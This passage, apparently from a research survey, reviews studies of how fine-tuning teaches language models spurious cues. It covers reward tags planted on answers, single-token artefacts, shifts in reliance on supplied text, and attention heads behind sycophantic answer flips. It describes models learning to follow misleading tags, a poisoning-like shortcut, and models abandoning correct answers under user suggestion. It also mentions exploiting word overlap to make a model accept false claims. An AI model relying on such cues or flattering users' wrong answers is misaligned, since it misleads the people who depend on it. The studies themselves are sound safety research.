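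The effect also occurs without LoRA. In single runs that trained all of Olmo-3-7B's weights on GSM8K, accuracy without the tag fell from 89.2% at p = 0.5 to 32.1% at p = 1. The average across eight LoRA ranks fell from 78.8% to 34.7%. The fully trained models started following the tag at a higher reliability than the LoRA models, though.

### Other wordings, small shares and instructions to ignore

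The wording of the tag mattered more at test time than in training. When tested with other tags, a version of Qwen3 trained on "Reward" followed "points" on 96.0% of questions, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. The model may have learned to follow words for something desirable, but the order of the tags changed with the model and the prompt template. For example, Gemma followed "temperature" on 95.3% of questions in another test.

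Reliance also carried over to tags in other formats. The same kind of Qwen3 model followed "(Quality: High)" on 80.0% of questions, a made-up reward-model score on 86.0% and a star rating on 91.3%. Jia and Wu also trained Qwen3 with a short elaboration attached to the correct option instead of a tag. When the elaboration was attached to a wrong option, this model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without the elaboration.

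A model can learn to rely on a tag from very few tagged examples. When nominally 1% of the training questions had tags (about 61 of 6,000), accuracy with a misleading tag was 47.8% for Gemma and 49.6% for Qwen3. Separate models trained without tags scored 81.5% and 66.8%, though on a larger set of test questions. Accuracy without the tag stayed above 80%. When 10% of the training questions had tags, accuracy with a misleading tag was about 8% for Gemma and 10% for Qwen3.

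Telling the models to ignore the tag made almost no difference. With the instruction, Qwen3 still followed the misleading tag on 97.0% of 300 questions and Gemma on all of them. The instruction raised Qwen3's correct answers from four to nine. Jia and Wu tried only one phrasing in this test, so another might work better.

Instructing the model in every training example to ignore the tag didn't help either, and the cue-follow rate stayed between 99.4% and 99.9%. The tag still matched the label in every example, so training didn't penalize the model for following it. In the two-cue model, adding the same instruction to every example leaves E[y x], and therefore the initial pull, unchanged.

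A competing tag was more effective. When the right option was tagged "(Correct answer)" and a wrong one had the reward tag, Qwen3 followed the reward tag only 13.8% of the time. An earlier run had given 78.6%, but Jia and Wu withdrew that figure because they couldn't reproduce it. The 13.8% result doesn't show a preference for the truth, because the correct answer also had a tag.

The one test of whether reliance on the tag comes with generally bad behaviour found no sign of it. Jia and Wu asked the models eight open-ended questions that other researchers had used to detect broad misalignment, and another AI model graded the answers. The grader flagged none of the 4,608 answers from models trained on tags. It flagged four from the comparison models, but one of those was a safe refusal, so the grading was not fully accurate.

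### Preference tuning with a perfect tag

A perfect tag has much the same advantage in DPO. The loss on a pair of outputs is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected output. Δ starts at zero for every pair, so widening any pair's gap initially lowers its loss at a rate of β/2. Relying on the tag widens every gap because the tag always marks the preferred letter.

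Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 this way with the reward tag always on the correct option. When a wrong option had the tag, it scored highest 80.9% of the time at β = 0.05 and 61.9% at β = 0.1, compared with 99.0% after supervised fine-tuning. At β = 0.5, option A scored highest on every question, so that run can't be used to measure the tag's effect.

A larger β may reduce reliance on the cue because it lets the loss level off sooner. For σ(βΔ) to reach 0.99, Δ has to be about 92 at β = 0.05 but only 46 at β = 0.1. However, the supervised run used a learning rate ten times as high as the DPO runs, so its greater reliance on the cue doesn't show that DPO is safer. These results also come from option scores rather than written answers.

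### Single tokens in LoRA fine-tuning

Accidental cues can be as small as one token. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts of one class only, then fine-tuned classifiers with LoRA. Stray markup or metadata might leave tokens like these in a dataset.

In the clearest test, every training text of one class contained a single date at a random place. A date was then added to all 25,000 test texts, regardless of class, and the predictions of a rank-64 adapter were counted.

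| | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date marked class 0 in training | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date marked class 1 in training | 512 | 24,488 |

The date therefore determined about 98% or more of the predictions. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked the original datasets and found few or no single tokens that came close to determining the class, so the experiment shows the effect a bad artefact can have rather than what happens in typical data.

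Mateos Salles and colleagues found that the effect of adapter rank appeared to depend on the strength of the cue. With a single token inserted in half the texts of one class, a higher rank made the smallest model more dependent on that token. When the inserted tokens made up 10% of each affected text, a higher rank usually seemed to make models less dependent on them. The researchers suggest that a small adapter limits what the model can memorise when the cue is weak, while a large one has room to learn the real task as well when the cue is strong.

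This is hard to judge from the measure used for both findings, which is the difference in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) between test texts with the tokens and clean ones. The tokens appear only in test texts from the class they marked in training, so they always indicate the right answer and can help only on texts the model would otherwise get wrong. If the model misses a share e of that class without the tokens, and half of the class's texts contain them, the difference can be at most e/(2n) for n classes. When e = 1, this limit is 25 points for two classes and 10 for five.

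| Difference with 10% of tokens inserted (points) | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake (22 million parameters), film reviews, 2 classes | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews, 2 classes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Snowflake, CommonsenseQA, 5 classes | 9.49 | 10.04 | 9.96 |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA, 5 classes | 3.45 | 3.08 | 2.98 |

By this calculation, Snowflake at rank 1 missed at least 81% of the clean reviews in the marked class. It had probably learned that a review without a date belongs to the other class, which was true of two thirds of such reviews in training. On CommonsenseQA, Snowflake's difference was close to the maximum possible at nearly every rank.

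Llama-3-8B may have relied on the tokens despite the small difference. A model that misses only 4% of the clean reviews can gain at most one point, even if the tokens determine its prediction for every review that contains them. A test with the tokens in the wrong class, like the test that produced the class counts, would show whether the model relies on them.

Training length also affected the result. Snowflake's difference was 13.2 points larger at rank 1 than at rank 64 after 500 steps, but only 0.9 points larger after 30,000 steps. Much of the apparent benefit of a higher rank may therefore come from learning the real task faster. Faster learning could also explain the opposite finding for single tokens, if larger adapters learn the token sooner too.

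The position of the tokens hardly mattered. For a larger Snowflake model at rank 1, the difference was 11.5 to 11.7 points whether the tokens came at the beginning, at the end or in random places. The difference varied a little more with the kind of token, from 11.5 points for dates to 9.9 for HTML tags and 8.3 for country names.

### Supervised and preference tuning compared

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods on the same artefacts. They trained instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a method that learns from outputs marked as good or bad. In each dataset, 10% or 90% of the examples had the artefact. Here are the average accuracies at 10% and then at 90%:

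| Task and artefact | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Passage questions, good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage questions, answers late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
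| Passage questions, good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, since DPO and KTO did better on maths and supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the passage questions. Those gaps already existed at 10%, so they don't show how the methods respond to more of the artefact. The changes from 10% to 90% are better evidence of that. DPO's accuracy barely moved on these tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lost 12 points when the answers came late in the passage (a skew in position like the one in SQuAD) and 36 points when the good answer was always "no answer".

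The 10% condition is also a weak baseline, because some of the models trained at 10% may already have relied on the artefact, and there is no condition without it. Fewer examples contain the artefact at 10% than at 90%, but where it appears, it seems to mark the good output just as reliably. Jia and Wu found substantial reliance when only 1% of the questions had tags.

Most of these artefacts are in the output, such as a date in the answer, so they aren't context cues. The tests also measure accuracy on a wider range of ordinary questions, which don't contain a cue that points to a wrong answer. As the results with reward tags showed, a model can pass such a test and still follow a misleading cue almost every time it appears.

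The training settings also differed. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data three times at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO went through it once at 0.000003. The supervised models probably moved much further from their starting weights, which could explain their larger changes even if both methods treat a spurious cue the same way.

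## Shifts in the use of context during instruction tuning

Ordinary instruction data often contains redundant cues, even though nobody plants reward tags in it. For example, the question "What is the capital of Thailand?" might come with a passage that names Bangkok. The model can use the passage as its cue, or it can answer from the word "Thailand" alone if it memorised the fact in pretraining. Training rewards the right answer either way, so instruction tuning can unintentionally shift the model's reliance between the supplied text and memory.

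### Use of the text rises, then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured this shift during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three general instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models every 50 steps on texts that contradict well-known facts. In one text, an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat. They then asked the model for the capital of Afghanistan and checked whether its output contained Herat (the text's answer) or Kabul (the memorised one). Other tests used altered biographies of real people, or asked the model to give a famous quotation a different ending, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow".

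When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, the share of answers that followed the text rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Average scores on four standard benchmarks kept improving long after the share began to fall. On the fictional events alone, the share rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. The researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion, after the parameters (weights) that hold a model's memorised knowledge. It appeared in all three model families.

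They don't ask the same questions without the text, so the share doesn't exactly measure reliance as defined earlier. But it should be close, since a model would be unlikely to name Herat as the Afghan capital unless the text gave that answer.

The early rise is harder to interpret than the fall. The tests use the instruction template from each training set, so some of the rise may come from the model learning to answer in that format. This can't explain the fall, because the model gets more practice with the template as training continues.

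### How the gradient changes direction

The explanation depends on two kinds of training example. In the first, the model needs the supplied text to answer, as when it is asked to rank football players from a table of scores. In the second, the model could answer without the text, as when it is given an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asked which country he plays for.

Goyal and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It reads a context token c (Bangkok), a subject token s (Thailand) and a relation token r (capital), and predicts the answer at the last position. The scores for the possible answers are

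f = α_c u(c) + α_s u(s) + α_r u(r)

where α is the attention weight on each token and u(x) is the set of answer scores that the value vector of token x contributes. The main result keeps the value weights fixed and trains only the attention, in these steps:

1. At first, the examples that need the text have a high loss, because the subject token contributes nothing useful. They dominate the gradient and move attention from the subject to the text.
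2. As the model learns to use the text, their loss falls and their gradient shrinks.
3. In the examples that the model can answer from memory, the subject token supports the right answer more strongly than the text does. Moving attention to the text has therefore raised their loss slightly. They now supply most of the gradient, which moves attention back to the subject.
4. In a test where the text contradicts memory, the two tokens support different answers. The share of answers that follow the text rises and falls with the attention on it.

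We can illustrate the reversal with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives a share a of its attention to the text and the rest to the subject. The right answer leads by 6a in examples that need the text, and by 4a + 8(1 − a) in examples the model can answer from memory. With equal numbers of both and the same logistic loss as in the earlier two-cue model, the first kind pushes a up with strength 6σ(−6a), and the second pushes it down with strength 4σ(−(8 − 4a)).

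| Attention on the text | Upward pull, text needed | Downward pull, memory enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.049 |

The pulls balance at a share of about 0.84. With small training steps, attention in this example would settle there, so the two pulls alone don't produce a long decline. The proof has a similar limitation, because it shows the gradient changing sign between the first and second updates, at some suitable learning rate, whereas the decline in real models lasts much longer.

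The same analysis also suggests that the decline could continue once training changes the value weights too. The model then starts to memorise answers it previously needed the text to give, and training on those examples no longer keeps attention on the text. In the invented example, if the subject token comes to contribute 3 to these examples' lead, the balance point drops from 0.84 to 0.67. Questions without any text also push attention towards the subject.

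In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the text rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this because information from the text also spreads to other positions in a deep network.

### Controls for other explanations

Ordinary overfitting, though a simpler explanation, seems unlikely because use of the text peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, while benchmark scores were still improving.

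Goyal and colleagues tested whether the models had instead memorised more of the facts that the tests contradict. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention countries or their capitals, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and tested it on texts that gave countries false capitals. The model's use of the text still rose and then fell during fine-tuning, so the shift extends to facts that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

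A shortage of training examples that include a text doesn't explain the decline either. Only around 30% of Alpaca's examples include one, but training on those alone produced the same decline. So did training on SQuAD, where every answer is in the passage. Asking the model to answer only from the supplied text didn't prevent the decline, and neither did training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

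Removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the text prevented most of the decline. Use of the text barely declined on Alpaca and didn't decline on SQuAD. The smaller dataset probably doesn't explain this, since the model trained only on Alpaca's examples with a text used about 30% of the data and still declined. This experiment is the best evidence for the gradient account in real models, because changing the supposed cause largely eliminated the effect.

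### What the repairs cost

Removing those examples also lowered the benchmark scores, and it requires data that keeps the text separate from the question. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other fixes.

One approach was to add training examples in which the text contradicts the model's memory and the label follows the text. A passage might give Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, with "Chiang Mai" as the correct output. Recalling the capital from the word "Thailand" instead of reading the passage then raises the loss. When the added examples equalled 10% of Alpaca, the model followed the altered biographies much more often but did no better on the quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%. Adding examples equal to only 1% of TULU made little difference.

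The other fix was to train only the query and key weights, so the value weights couldn't store new facts. This helped on the fictional events but not on the biographies or quotations, and it can also limit benchmark performance.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies the first fix to systems that answer from retrieved documents by adding contradictory passages to the training data. The drop on SQuAD is a reason to test such systems on truthful documents too, since a model can learn to rely less on its memory even when the memory and the document agree.

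### Losing track of the user's text in chat format

After instruction tuning, a model can also use the supplied text less even when it has no competing fact in memory. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* when they used the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They attribute it to a bias in how the model treats the two roles, learned from training responses that hardly rely on what the user wrote.

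In their main test, Wang and colleagues planted a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. They compared the base and official instruction-tuned versions of eight models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the tuned models made more errors in chat format than their base versions. When the researchers removed the chat format's role markers, the tuned models' errors fell sharply, and some did better than their base versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them.

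Tuning had therefore left the ability to find the sentence largely intact. The markers changed how far the model used it.

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues measured attention at the point where the answer begins. In every model, adding the role markers reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's tokens. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 showed the same shift but made no errors at the lengths tested, so a fall in attention to the user's text isn't enough to make retrieval fail.

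Wang and colleagues then scaled down the attention to everything outside the user's text. Recall in Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, closing a little under half of the gap, and the same change closed about a third in the 7B version. These gains may be slightly overstated, because they chose the strength of the intervention on the same test. Accuracy fell slightly on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. They acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

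Wang and colleagues' evidence about the training data is less direct than that of Goyal and colleagues. They scored each training response by the attention it gave to the user's turns, and counted those above 0.6 as dependent on the user's text. Only 10% of the examples in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM qualified. If attention is a fair guide to dependence, a model trained on these datasets has little reason to learn to use the user's text. Training on data with more or fewer such examples would test the claim better.

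Wang and colleagues' repair adds a special token to each user turn that the response depends on, and to the test questions. After tuning on ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B recalled 70.1% of the key words with the token, compared with 33.8% after ordinary tuning. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. But the same Llama-2 model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The token is itself a learned cue, and they warn that a model may also associate it with other features of the examples that contained it, such as their style.

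### Tuning with and without a text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, study what changes when the training examples come with a relevant text. An earlier version of the work, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), fine-tuned three models on the same 29,000 examples in two ways. If i is the instruction, c the text and r the response, the losses are

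without the text: L = −Σ_t log p(r_t | i, r_<t)

with the text: L = −Σ_t log p(r_t | i, c, r_<t)

Both losses cover only the response, so the model never has to learn to produce the text itself. The models trained with the text were on average 5.5 percentage points more accurate on 11 sets of questions with passages. The gain was larger on a set whose passages contradict common knowledge:

| | Trained without the text | Trained with the text |
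|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

When the test questions had no passage, the models trained with the text did only about as well as the others, or worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model given the text during training needs to retrieve fewer facts from its weights and gradually forgets some of them. A variant that also computed the loss on the text kept more of this knowledge but used supplied passages less well. Lee and colleagues recommend switching between two models or adapters depending on whether a text is available.

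The results are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues compare the end points of two kinds of tuning, which can't show whether use of the text peaked during tuning. They also trained a version on passages and answers that contradicted the model's knowledge, which averaged 53.6% on the 11 sets, against 59.2% for training on the original passages. Most of those sets have truthful passages, so this drop resembles the loss on SQuAD after Goyal and colleagues added contradictory examples.

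Stronger reliance on the text can also make a model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The scores also fell among answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't explain the whole drop. Lee and colleagues found no loss on eight general benchmarks, but those mostly test knowledge and reasoning rather than whether a model follows an open-ended request.

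### Which passages a tuned model uses

Tuning can also change which passages a model follows when it answers. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tracked Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested how often the models' answers agreed with a passage, and how this varied with the passage's length, fluency and similarity to the question.

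Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For length, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passage the model followed is longer than a randomly chosen one it didn't. A value of 0.5 means length doesn't distinguish the two groups, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to follow shorter passages.

During supervised fine-tuning, all the models increasingly followed passages that were more similar to the question, more fluent and shorter. (The abstract lists high length among the favoured features, but the results and conclusion report a shift towards shorter passages.) Wangsajaya and colleagues call these features shortcuts because the models' growing sensitivity to them didn't improve accuracy.

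AUROC is a correlation, so it doesn't measure reliance in the sense used here. For example, short passages may be easier to follow because they contain fewer competing names. Still, the change in AUROC probably comes from the model, since the same passages are tested at every stage. Testing whether the model relies on similarity itself would require rewording a passage to share more words with the question without changing its claims.

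The distinction matters because similarity to the question is a cue to relevance, not proof of it. One of the measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. For the question "What is the capital city of Afghanistan?", compare two invented passages:

| Passage | Jaccard similarity | Answers the question |
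|---|---|---|
| "The capital city of Afghanistan is famous for kites" | 0.60 | no |
| "After the earthquake, the government moved its seat from Kabul to Herat" | 0.06 | yes |

Search engines use word overlap because relevant passages usually share words with the question, so a model goes wrong only if it treats overlap as sufficient. In two of the three test sets, every passage supports an answer to its question, so a model that follows only the passages worded like the question is ignoring relevant text because of its wording. Someone could also exploit this preference by repeating the likely question in a passage to get a model to accept a false claim.

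### When ignoring the text is the right response

Less use of the text isn't always a loss. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models false claims in two forms. The terse form was one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The longer form added supporting details, such as his being drafted into the NBA. These are the shares of prompts on which the models followed the false claim, before and after tuning:

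| | Terse claim | Detailed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues argue that rejecting a bare falsehood is the sensible response. But the details added to the passage were also false, and they removed most of the tuned models' resistance. Tuning made the models less likely to accept unsupported claims without making them much better at resisting fabricated support. How much a model should rely on context also depends on the task. A model summarising a contract should follow the contract even where it is unusual, whereas a model reading an unknown website has more reason to weigh the text against its prior knowledge.

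Other comparisons of finished models mostly suggest that tuning reduces the influence of context. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models generally follow contradictory text at least as often as their tuned versions. The exception is Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the text 18.1% more on average. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added context lowered performance on factual items by 13.5% to 31.9% in three base models, and still lowered it by 4.5% to 15.3% in the tuned versions.

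Goyal and colleagues found a smaller net change, with Llama-2-7B following the text slightly more at the end than at the start. Their starting point may be low because the template was unfamiliar. Most of their texts are also full passages, and Pandere and colleagues likewise found little difference between base and tuned models on full passages. The studies agree more on the direction of the later change than on its size. When the training data lets a model answer without the text, further tuning tends to weaken the model's use of the text.

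### Whether later stages undo the shift

Goyal and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, which developers usually follow with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that these later stages have varying effects on a model's sensitivity to a passage's features. In Llama-3.2-1B, DPO returned the sensitivities to about their level before supervised fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it strengthened the preference for passages similar to the question.

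The difference between the 8B and 1B models has been attributed to their preference data. In the 8B model's data, the Jaccard similarity to the question was on average 0.031 higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones, compared with 0.008 higher in the 1B model's data. Under DPO, a feature that is more common in preferred responses can act as a cue to the reward. The direction of such differences broadly matched the direction of the models' sensitivity after DPO across the question-answering sets, but the match was weaker on a claim-verification set.

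This is plausible, but it rests on only two datasets, and the models also differ in size and supervised training. One of the averages also looks distorted. The rejected responses for the 8B model have a mean reading-ease score of −166, while ordinary prose scores roughly between 0 and 100. A few outputs that aren't normal prose, such as code or long unbroken strings, could produce that figure. Training the same model separately on two preference sets that differ only in similarity to the question would be a better test.

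Reinforcement learning mostly kept the direction that DPO had set. The loss in chat format also persisted through later training in at least some models, since Llama-2-13B-Chat had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback when Wang and colleagues tested it.

It is less certain that newer models show the rise and fall. Wangsajaya and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on questions that Goyal and colleagues had written, and its answers followed the text about 80% to 90% of the time throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But they saved the model only every 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning, and Goyal and colleagues often found the peak well before step 1,000. Testing the newer model every 50 steps would show whether they missed a peak.

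## Whether fine-tuning builds new cue mechanisms or adjusts old ones

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning can change when a model uses an ability without removing it. When a tuned model gives up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one, it may have learned to do this during fine-tuning, or it may be using attention heads that already made the base model follow suggestions.

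### What each hypothesis predicts

If fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, the base model should lack the heads that make the tuned model follow a cue. Restoring the base model's weights in those heads should then stop the tuned model from following the cue. If fine-tuning adjusts old mechanisms, the same heads should matter in both models, and a small change should be enough to make the base model follow the cue.

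Copying weights is hard to interpret because a head's output depends on both its own weights and the vectors it receives from earlier layers. Suppose a hypothetical head's score for the cued letter is w × x, where w is its weight and x is the signal from earlier layers. If the other tokens have a combined score of 2, the letter's share of the head's attention is σ(wx − 2).

| | Weight | Signal | Attention to the cued letter |
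|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Tuned model | 2.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Tuned model with the base weight | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Base model with the tuned weight | 2.1 | 0.5 | 28% |

Fine-tuning acted mainly on the signal here, so copying the weight between the base and tuned models changes almost nothing in either direction. If fine-tuning had instead raised the weight to 8 and left the signal at 0.5, the tuned model's share would be 88%, and copying the base weight back would reduce it to 27%. The test can therefore show whether the change is in the weight, but if the change is elsewhere, it can't show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or adjusted an old one.

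Earlier work on other abilities mostly suggested that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) cites two such studies from 2024. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to follow what a text says about each thing it mentions. They found that fine-tuning improved this ability but largely preserved the original circuit, the set of model components that performs it. Jain and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can act as a thin wrapper around existing abilities.

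### Eight heads behind four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues looked for the attention heads that make models change their answers to multiple-choice questions. They used four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong label.

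They replaced each head's output with its output on the prompt without the cue, then ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed. Replacing the top eight together reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, far more than replacing random sets did. In Qwen-2.5-14B it reversed only 44%, so the effect is spread across more heads in that model. For Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues tested a set of seven heads on suggested answers only, and it reversed 80% of the flips.

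Heads selected on all four kinds of cue together could include a separate group for each kind. But heads selected using only three kinds still reversed 81% to 98% of the flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B when tested on the fourth. This is good evidence that different kinds of cue share heads, although a test question could also have appeared in the selection data with a different cue.

The identified heads matter much less when a question has no answer options. On open trivia questions, replacing their outputs reversed 16% of the flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, compared with up to 5% for random sets of heads. Much of what the heads do may be specific to picking a letter.

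A head's output on the prompt without the cue may also already contain the correct answer. Substituting that output would then reverse flips even if the head only passes on the model's final choice and does not read the cue. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with heads that select answers in general.

### Opinion heads and answer heads

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles with a third prompt, which contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's answer should then change from D to B, for example, because B now labels the correct text. A head that matters both for this change and for the effect of a user's opinion helps to deliver answers, while one that matters only when the prompt contains an opinion probably carries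 the opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stated opinion starts to affect the vector at the last token around layer 12, while the answer letter appears only from layer 17. Chen and colleagues call the ten strongest attention heads before layer 17 opinion heads and the ten strongest from layer 17 onward answer retrieval heads. On questions where the model had always adopted the user's wrong answer, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads reduced the rate of adoption to 13.5%.

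Gupta and colleagues single out six heads in the same Llama model for several experiments. Three are in layers 15 and 16, where Chen and colleagues found the opinion, and three are in layers 17 to 20, where Chen and colleagues found answer retrieval. This suggests that Gupta and colleagues' heads include both kinds.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base model. A head's effect is the fraction of the change in the answer scores that is undone when the head's output is replaced.

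| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

Most heads in both groups therefore existed before instruction tuning. Tuning left the answer heads almost unchanged and seems to have strengthened the opinion heads, as the adjustment hypothesis predicts.

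The doubling is probably an overestimate. Choosing the ten opinion heads that are strongest in the tuned model favours heads whose effect happens to be higher there. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was 33%. The questions were in chat format for the tuned model and plain text for the base model, so format may also have contributed to the increase. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

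User pressure can also work through other heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Several of the others carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

### Copying the base model's weights back

Gupta and colleagues ran the copying test on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. They replaced the query and output weights of six attention heads with those from the base model. Three of the heads were readers, whose strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the cued option. The other three were writers, which attend mostly to other tokens, though replacing them reverses many flips.

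The cue-follow rate was 80% before the copy and 81%–82% after it. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to 95%–99%. Copying the keys and values in the Tulu model gave the same result, as did copying one whole attention layer.

In the other direction, copying the feed-forward weights of the first two layers from the tuned model into the base model raised the base model's cue-follow rate in chat format from 21% to 57%. Copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. Accuracy without the cue also rose, from 3% to 72%, so these layers hold much of what the model needs to answer in chat format at all.

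These results resemble the invented example of a head with an old weight and a new signal. They are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning built cue-following into the weights of these six heads, but it could easily have built new mechanisms elsewhere in the model.

Fine-tuning could have built a new mechanism in the early layers, such as a detector for questions from a user, whose output then drives the old heads. Copying weights into the later heads wouldn't remove it. This is a realistic possibility because copying the early layers into the base model was enough to produce the behaviour. The tuned model might also have acquired other heads that do the same job as the six and compensate for them.

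The six heads also differ from the eight that reversed 92% of the flips. Only one of the three readers is among those eight, so the copy included at most four of the eight. Gupta and colleagues therefore claim only that later training doesn't build the circuit they identified, and they accept that it may change these heads and other parts of the model.

A different comparison also suggests, though weakly, that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms. It involved resetting one attention layer at a time to its output without the cue. Resetting the most effective layer removed 51% of the flips in base models and 54% in tuned ones, and that layer was the same in the base and tuned models for three of five pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish that the two percentages match.

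### How prompt format misleads

If the heads already exist in base models, it may seem odd that tuned models appear to flip more often. Much of the difference comes from the prompt format. These are Gupta and colleagues' flip rates for base and then tuned models, on questions that both answered correctly without the cue:

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% → 62.4% | 0.0% → 62.2% |
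| Gemma-2-9b | 70.5% → 25.1% | 2.0% → 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% → 58.4% | 0.0% → 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% → 19.3% | 45.9% → 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% → 7.8% | 20.5% → 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% → 43.0% | 19.4% → 77.4% |

In chat format, the base versions of both Gemma models and Llama hardly ever flip, so tuning seems to create cue-following. In plain text, the same base models flip on 70% to 75% of the questions, and tuning lowers the rate.

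The plain-text fall is statistically significant in four of the six models, but not in Gemma-2-2b or OLMo-2. OLMo-2 flipped more often after tuning, but this increase was no longer significant when Gupta and colleagues used written answers instead of letter scores.

Plain text isn't a neutral test format either, because people mostly use tuned models in chat format. The plain-text results show that base models follow cues, but not that tuned models follow them less in ordinary use.

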